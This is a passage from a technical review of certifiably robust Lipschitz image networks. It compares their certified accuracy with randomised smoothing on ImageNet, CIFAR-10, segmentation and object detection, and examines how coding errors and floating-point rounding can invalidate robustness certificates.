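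| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, original | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| LiResNet, rerun | 98 million | no | 47.3 | 35.3 |
| LiResNet with dense layers | 83 million | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

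The baseline for LiResNet varies slightly between papers, but the choice barely affects comparisons of certified accuracy. When Lai and colleagues trained a larger version, its clean accuracy was 1.7 points above the original figure, while its certified accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Their rerun with generated data reached 50.9% clean accuracy, which is also higher than the figure in the table, and 38.4% certified accuracy, which is nearly the same.

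Lai and colleagues also measured how each of their changes to LiResNet contributed to BRONet's result without generated data:

1. The logit annealing loss raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%.
2. Replacing a learned layer that reduces the resolution with a pooling step that preserves length raised it to 37.1%.
3. Replacing most of the regularised convolutions with BRO layers raised it to 37.6%.

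The loss thus contributed more than the new layer and pooling combined, though the order of the changes may affect how much each one appears to contribute. On ImageNet, BRONet also keeps some regularised convolutions at its start, because Lai and colleagues found these helped training.

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt beats earlier work by 3 points. But BRONet trained with generated data is only 0.5 points behind the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, a difference of about 250 of the 50,000 validation images. Retraining both networks from different random weights could easily change a gap this small.

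LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, so this near-tie means that a very large network isn't needed to match the best certified accuracy so far at this radius. Two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points, nearly closing its 3.6-point gap to the largest LipNeXt. LipNeXt's remaining advantage is mainly in clean accuracy, where it leads by 4.7 points. Of the images that each network classifies correctly, BRONet certifies 78% and LipNeXt 72%.

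Despite the near-tie, larger networks may still be useful, since their gains could add to those from generated data. On CIFAR-10, generated data raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 6 points. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on ImageNet without generated data, so the obvious next experiment is to add it.

### Radius 1, width and depth

Training a network to certify a larger radius greatly lowers its clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for radius 1, aiming for margins that would certify up to 1.5 times the test radius. The two-billion-parameter version reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, and the one-billion version reached 40.2% and 21.1%. LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, reached 18.8% and 14.2%. The LipNeXt with 57.0% clean accuracy is a different network from the one with 22.4% certified accuracy at radius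 1.

To find out how best to use additional parameters, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They varied either the number of channels (the width) or the number of blocks (the depth). Each row of the table compares two networks of about the same size. Certified accuracy is in per cent at radius 1:

| Parameters | Width, with 32 blocks | Certified | Blocks, with width 2,048 | Certified |
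|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 | 22.9 | 8 | 22.4 |
| 128 million | 1,456 | 24.5 | 16 | 24.7 |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 26.2 | 32 | 26.2 |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 28.2 | 64 | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 30.0 | 128 | 26.8 |

Doubling the network's size by widening it adds 1.6 to 2.0 points each time, with no sign of slowing down. Deepening it instead adds 2.3 points for the first doubling, then 1.5 and 0.7, and nothing beyond 64 blocks. Clean accuracy follows the same pattern, although the 30.7% printed for eight blocks may be a misprint for 40.7%, which would fit the other values much better.

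The gains from depth may not end where the table suggests. In a third experiment, Hu and colleagues fixed the size at one billion parameters and varied depth and width together. Networks with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 blocks reached certified accuracies of 28.6%, 29.2%, 30.0%, 29.6% and 28.9%. The 128-block network has a width of 2,048, the same shape as the network in the bottom row of the table, but its certified accuracy is 2.1 points higher. They don't explain the discrepancy. If the higher figure is right, depth still helps beyond 64 blocks. In both experiments, 32 wide blocks work better than 128 narrow ones at one billion parameters.

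Wider networks also take longer to train. On the full ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network took 17.8 minutes per pass through the training images on hardware equivalent to eight H100 processors, twice as long as the one-billion-parameter version. The larger network's certified accuracy was 0.9 points higher at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points higher at radius 1.

### Compared with smoothing and ordinary networks

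Randomised smoothing certifies far more ImageNet photographs at radius 1 than LipNeXt, which certifies 22.4%. The original method of Cohen and colleagues certified 37% in 2019, with a clean accuracy of 57%. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. They certified 54% at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 77%. The 54% is about 32 points above LipNeXt's result, so the best smoothing method today leads by at least that much.

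Size alone will not close this gap. If each doubling of LipNeXt's size kept adding 1.3 points, it would take about 25 doublings to gain 32 points. Smoothing can use large, pre-trained networks without changing their weights, while a Lipschitz network usually has to be trained from scratch.

However, the two kinds of certificate are not equivalent, because a smoothing certificate is only probabilistic. Computing one also takes so many passes through the network that researchers typically test smoothing on at most 1,000 ImageNet images. At an accuracy near 54%, the standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.6 points, far too small to explain the difference in accuracy.

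On CIFAR-10, the gap is smaller. Hu and colleagues compared the LiResNet with dense layers and generated data to smoothing methods published up to 2022. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent:

| Radius | LiResNet | Smoothing, 2019 | Best smoothing method up to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 79.3 |
| 0.5 | 52.2 | 43.0 | 65.5 |
| 0.75 | 41.7 | 32.0 | 51.9 |
| 1 | 35.1 | 22.0 | 39.8 |

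LiResNet has higher certified accuracy than the original smoothing method at every radius, but trails the best smoothing method by 5 to 13 points. At radius 1, its clean accuracy is 68.1%, compared with 56.1% for the best smoothing method. The diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 35.5% at that radius, almost the same as LiResNet's, but a higher clean accuracy of 81.5%.

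Making a network certifiable still lowers its clean accuracy, even at small radii, and the drop is much larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt reaches 92.7%, about 3 points below the ordinary network in the Parseval experiments. On ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches 57.0% with two billion parameters. An ordinary ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, reached 74.8% after only 30 passes through the training data in the Muon experiments, and the best ordinary classifiers passed 90% in 2021 with additional data.

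### Limits on each pixel

All these certificates limit the Euclidean length of a perturbation. Another common standard (ℓ∞) limits the largest change to any single value, typically to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than twelve times the standard radius, so a Euclidean certificate of ordinary size is of little use. Orthogonal layers don't help, because matrices that preserve ℓ∞ distance can only reorder the values and flip their signs, which leaves almost nothing to train. The ℓ∞-distance network therefore replaces the weighted sum in each neuron with the largest difference between the input and a trained list of numbers. Changing each input value by at most ε changes this largest difference by at most ε, so each layer is 1-Lipschitz for the ℓ∞ distance. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance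 Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports 40.1% certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with such a network. Interval bound propagation, which Lai and colleagues list among the alternatives to Lipschitz networks, instead calculates a range for every value in the network, layer by layer.

### Labelling every pixel

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class, such as "road" or "person", to each pixel instead of one class to the whole image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a standard convolutional network for this task. The Lipschitz version uses dilated convolutions, which the Orthogonium library supports. Where it joins the outputs of N parallel branches, it divides them by √N to keep the bound unchanged.

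One could certify each pixel separately from its own margin, but that would ignore the fact that an attacker has to spread a single perturbation over the whole image. Massena and colleagues use this to get a stronger guarantee:

1. Compute the certified radius Rᵢ of each correctly labelled pixel i. To change the pixel's label, its scores must move by at least L · Rᵢ.
2. The scores of different pixels are separate entries in the output, so the squares of their movements add up. A perturbation of length ε moves the whole output by at most L · ε. It can therefore change a set of pixels only if the sum of their Rᵢ² is at most ε².
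3. Sort the pixels by radius and add up the squares, starting with the smallest, until the sum would exceed ε². The number of pixels counted is the most that any perturbation of length ε can change.

For example, suppose four pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. A perturbation of length 0.07 might change any one of them. But the squares of the three smallest radii add up to 0.0050, which is more than 0.07² = 0.0049, so the perturbation can change at most two of the four at once. In an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels where every pixel had a radius of only 0.0003, a perturbation of length 0.1 could change at most 11% of the pixels.

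Massena and colleagues tested this on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and compared it with SegCertify, a smoothing method for segmentation. For SegCertify, they counted pixels for which it abstained as errors. Certified pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that are guaranteed to keep a correct label:

| Radius | Method | Passes per image | Time per image | Certified pixel accuracy, % |
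|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 s | 81.8 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 60 s | 53.5 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 62 s | 83.1 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 s | 77.3 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 60 s | 38.9 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 63 s | 84.8 |

With enough passes, smoothing is more accurate, but it takes about 600 times as long. Part of its advantage comes from using an unconstrained network. When Massena and colleagues applied smoothing to a Lipschitz network on pictures of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to improve on the Lipschitz certificate.

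These radii are tiny for such large images. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over all the values of a Cityscapes image, changes each value by about 0.014 grey levels.

High pixel accuracy can also hide the loss of small objects. The intersection over union (IoU) for a class is the number of pixels correctly given that label, divided by the number that belong to the class in the true labels, the prediction or both. For "person", the certified network has an IoU of 47.4% without a perturbation. The guaranteed value falls to 31.8% at radius 0.01, 11.4% at 0.05 and 3.8% at 0.1. People occupy few pixels, so according to the bound, a perturbation aimed only at them can remove almost all of them while most of the street keeps its correct labels. The true worst case may be milder, because the bound allows score changes that may be impossible to produce by changing the image.

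The same problem appears in a medical task, for which Massena and colleagues trained a network to mark polyps in images from inside the body. Missing a polyp could harm the patient, but at radius 0.1 the certificate guarantees only that the network misses no more than 61% of the polyp pixels.

As in classification, there is a trade-off between accuracy and certificates. A Lipschitz network tuned for accuracy labelled 92.1% of the Cityscapes pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for an unconstrained network of the same design. The gap in average IoU over all classes was much larger, with 51.8% for the Lipschitz network and 64.6% for the unconstrained one. The Lipschitz network's margins were still too small for useful certificates, so Massena and colleagues trained a different one for the certified results.

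### Finding objects

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) adapts SSD, a convolutional detector that finds objects at several scales in a single pass. It constrains the layers that extract features and assign classes, but leaves the layers that position the boxes unconstrained, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict continuous values such as box positions.

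LipSSD has no certificates, and its unconstrained layers are one obstacle to getting them. The constrained part is not 1-Lipschitz either, because it keeps one max-pooling layer with overlapping patches. A single input value can be the largest in up to nine patches, so this layer can triple distances. It is also hard to turn a bound on the scores into a guarantee about the detected objects, because the detector discards overlapping boxes in a final step and its accuracy depends on how well the remaining boxes match the true ones.

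Lébé and colleagues therefore measured robustness with attacks. The usual score is mAP@50, which combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 50%. They tested LipSSD and SLipSSD, a variant whose scaled layers allow a larger Lipschitz constant, on three datasets: everyday photographs (Pascal VOC), traffic scenes (KITTI) and simulated views of runways (LARD). The table gives mAP@50 in per cent without an attack and under two attacks, one aimed at the classes and one at the positions of the boxes:

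| Dataset and attack length | Detector | Clean | Attack on classes | Attack on positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 |
| Pascal VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| KITTI, 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
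| LARD, 1 | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 |
| LARD, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 |

On KITTI, LipSSD loses 3 points of clean accuracy and keeps most of its accuracy under attack. On LARD, it loses almost no clean accuracy, but attacks still defeat it on most images. On Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes, it loses 22 points of clean accuracy. Some of this loss may arise because the orthogonality constraint rules out the pre-trained weights that detectors commonly start from. LipSSD also takes about twice as long to train as SSD, but prediction takes no longer.

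Adversarial training improves both kinds of detector. Lébé and colleagues trained SSD and SLipSSD on the two attacks in the table and tested them on Pascal VOC with perturbations of length 5. SSD did slightly better against these two attacks, scoring 16.8% and 33.3%, compared with 13.2% and 31.9% for SLipSSD. SLipSSD did better against each of four attacks that were not used in training. Its lead was largest against an attack that makes the detector predict the wrong class, where it scored 53.7% and SSD scored 38.4%.

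## Does the guarantee survive computer arithmetic?

The theorems behind the certificates assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. A computer rounds most results, and its program may stop an iterative method early or contain mistakes. A certificate can therefore be wrong for four reasons: the program underestimates a norm, a layer meets its constraint only approximately, the code differs from the proof, or the finished network rounds its scores. Researchers have documented all four problems.

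### Underestimated norms

Brau and colleagues warn that stopping power iteration early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. The effect can be slight on ordinary networks. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) recomputed the certificates of three dense networks trained with GloRo, using an upper bound on every norm. The share of test images with a certificate fell from 46.42% to 46.12% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, and from 95.76% to 95.74% on MNIST at radius 0.3.

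The estimate can also be far too low. Tobler and colleagues found an error in GloRo's reference code, in the step that rescales the vector between rounds of power iteration. The error lowered the estimates for layers with very small weights. The researchers took an MNIST network trained without protection and altered it to trigger the error. According to the code, the network classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of those certified images.

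### Approximate constraints

SOC and LOT compute their layers with a series or an iteration that has to stop somewhere. Lai and colleagues point to earlier work which noted that SOC's shortened series can break the 1-Lipschitz bound. The size of the violation follows from the series itself. Each singular value of the shortened layer is the size of the complex number

1 + iθ + (iθ)²/2! + (iθ)³/3! + …,

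cut off after the chosen number of terms, where θ is at most 2.1 because of SOC's scaling. The full series always gives 1. The six terms used in training give up to 1.0047, which compounds to about 10% over 20 layers. The twelve terms used for prediction exceed 1 by less than 0.00001. Certificates from the longer series are therefore almost exact, provided that the scaling really keeps θ below 2.1.

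LOT's Newton iteration can leave a layer far from orthogonal if the singular values of its weights differ greatly. Lai and colleagues observed this even with 64-bit numbers, both at the start of training and after a few epochs. They measured the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, which is 1 for an orthogonal matrix. A high condition number means the layer is not orthogonal, but the certificate depends only on the largest singular value. In exact arithmetic, the iteration brings that value toward 1 from below, so only rounding errors could push it above 1. The condition number does not show whether this happened.

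### Coding errors and how tests find them

Boissin and colleagues test the layers in their Orthogonium library by measuring what the code actually computes. For a convolution, the test has three steps:

1. Run the layer on 8 × 8 images in which one value is 1 and all the others are 0. Each output is one column of the layer's matrix.
2. Compute all the singular values of this matrix.
3. Check that they lie within 0.0001 of 1.

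Even with 64 channels, the matrix has only 4,096 columns. The small image also helps expose padding errors, because much of it lies near a border. For larger layers, the library uses faster norm estimates, which Boissin and colleagues check against the explicit matrix.

Activations and residual blocks are nonlinear, so no single matrix describes them. For these layers, the test computes the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, at random inputs and checks that its spectral norm is at most 1.0001. For blocks with trainable weights, it measures the norm before and after ten training steps.

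These tests exposed an error in the published Householder activation, which uses reflections. The formula lacked a factor of 1/√2, so the activation could stretch distances by √2. In a network with ten such activations, L could be as high as 32 instead of 1, and the certified radii could be 32 times too large. With the factor restored, all singular values lie within 0.00001 of 1.

A Jacobian test can disprove a bound but not prove it, because it checks only sampled inputs. Test tolerances also let some layers in the library pass with singular values up to 0.005 away from 1, and an excess of 0.005 per layer compounds to 28% over 50 layers.

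Attacks provide another check, because if a network's accuracy under attack is lower than its certified accuracy, some certificates must be false. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on a medium-sized BRONet for CIFAR-10. The network passed at radius 36/255, with 76.1% accuracy under attack and 69.9% certified accuracy. The check could still miss moderate errors in L because of the 6.2-point gap between the two figures.

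GloRo's code also certified, at every radius, any image whose scores were all equal, although such an image lies exactly on a decision boundary. Exact ties are rare, so tests on ordinary images would probably miss this fault. Tobler and colleagues found it, along with a rounding problem that could make the code compute L = 0 for networks with extremely small weights.

### Rounding in the finished network

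Even if L is correct, the network in use computes its scores in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. Its output therefore changes in small jumps. Two arbitrarily close inputs can produce outputs that differ by a whole jump, so the program has no useful Lipschitz constant.

The bound on the exact network is usually loose, and one might hope that this slack absorbs the rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that it does not. Starting from test images, Murray searched along the line to a decision boundary for pairs of inputs that the rounded network classifies differently, even though an exact certifier guarantees the same answer. The search found 30 pairs for each of three networks in each format:

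| Format | Significant binary digits | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| float32 | 24 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At float32, the usual format for running such networks, these radii are far too small to matter in practice. Murray also searched around unmodified test images at the standard radii and found no false certificates for the three networks as trained. But someone who controls the weights can add large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic and leave large rounding errors in float32. The norms, and so the certificates, hardly change. With this alteration, the search found 24 false certificates on MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued). Each altered network lost less than two points of accuracy.

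Murray's remedy is to subtract the rounding errors from the margin. A prediction keeps its certificate at radius ε if, for every rival class,

margin − K · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here K bounds how fast the margin, the difference between the two scores, can change in exact arithmetic. E₁ bounds the margin's rounding error at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at every other image within the radius. The proof needs both because it uses E₁ to go from the rounded network to the exact one at the original image, applies the Lipschitz bound, and then uses E₂ to return to the rounded network at the other image.

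The program computes these errors layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly the layer's spectral norm and adds new error, which grows with the number of inputs per neuron, the size of the values and the coarseness of the number format. The program also checks at each layer that no number can overflow.

Worst-case errors accumulate quickly, so Murray offers a tighter version for use before a network goes into service. It runs the network in float64 as well, measures the actual rounding error at the image, and replaces worst-case sizes of intermediate values with measured ones. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for float32 networks:

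| Dataset and radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

CIFAR-10 is affected most because its images are long vectors compared with the radius. In Murray's measure, the typical input is 207 times as long as the perturbation, and rounding errors grow with the length of the whole input. A network of almost the same shape, trained on handwritten characters, lost only 0.8 points without any measurements. In float64, accounting for rounding removed no certificates.

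### The price of a sound bound

Tobler and colleagues removed the faults in the certifier by proving its code correct. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about programs. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and bounds the norms by Gram iteration, which approaches them from above. To keep the fractions short, it cuts them to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the part removed. It always overestimates square roots.

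Computing the norms took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. After that, certifying each image took about 8 milliseconds. The proof takes a few standard theorems about matrices as given and assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. The certifier accepts only dense ReLU networks without biases.

Simpler formulas also give safe upper bounds on the norms, but they are far too loose. On Murray's networks, the Frobenius norm and a similar formula based on row and column sums overestimated each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Over the whole network, the overestimate grew to a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰. Even a factor of 10⁴ would shrink a certified radius of 0.141 to 0.000014.

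Murray instead runs Gram iteration in ordinary float64 and tracks its rounding error. After each matrix product, the program bounds the difference between the computed and exact results and carries that bound into the final norm. For the CIFAR-10 network, this took 19.5 seconds on a laptop instead of 19 hours, and each layer's bound agreed with the exact calculation to about ten digits. Certifying an image then took 6 to 14 milliseconds. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program used in the experiments.

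Tracking rounding this way also preserves more certificates than the main alternative. With measurements, Murray's method kept 77% of the CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy. ERAN, a verifier that adds a rounding term to every product in its analysis, kept 7% of the accuracy it had certified, even though Murray had configured it to undercount the rounding.

### Large networks and 16-bit numbers

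The networks certified with these methods are small and fully connected. Tobler and colleagues' networks have between 0.2 and 1.8 million weights, and the largest in Murray's study has about 4.2 million, in five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Murray's theorems about individual layers hold for any matrix, so they probably extend to convolutions with a sound norm bound, but the experiments include no convolutions. The CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 57.7%, far below the 92.7% of the best LipNeXt.

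LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters and trains with 16-bit numbers, so Brau and colleagues note that its bound depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Murray's method certified nothing at float16. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training large networks, is coarser, with eight significant binary digits. Murray's rule for rejecting a layer would limit each neuron to 2,048 inputs at float16 and 256 at bfloat16, and the billion-parameter LipNeXt has 4,096 channels. The present theory therefore could not confirm LipNeXt's certificates for a network that runs in bfloat16, though they could still be correct. Graphics processors often add up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, which reduces the error, but the theory does not yet model this.

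Rounding to bfloat16 matters at the standard radii. The grey level 128/255 becomes 0.5039 instead of 0.5020. For a CIFAR image of uniform mid-grey, this moves the input a distance of 0.108, three quarters of the usual radius. Rounding also changes the weights. It raises the spectral norm of a random orthogonal matrix of size 4,096 from 1 to about 1.002, and over LipNeXt's 96 matrix multiplications the bound on L would grow to about 1.2.

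A network can run in a different number format from the one it was trained in. Float64 represents every bfloat16 number exactly, so one can convert the trained weights to float64, bound the norms of the converted matrices, and run the network in float64. If the time for Murray's norm computation continues to quadruple each time the width doubles, the 64 matrices of the billion-parameter LipNeXt would take about 14 hours on the same laptop.

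Float32 would probably not be precise enough for such a proof. For a mid-grey image of 224 × 224 pixels and matrices with evenly spread entries, Murray's formula gives a worst-case rounding error in the hundreds, far above any useful margin. The actual error would be much smaller, because most rounding errors cancel. In float64 the same formula gives a worst-case error of less than 0.000001. Murray's theory does not include the rounding from the square roots in LipNeXt's final pooling step, so a complete proof would also have to cover that.
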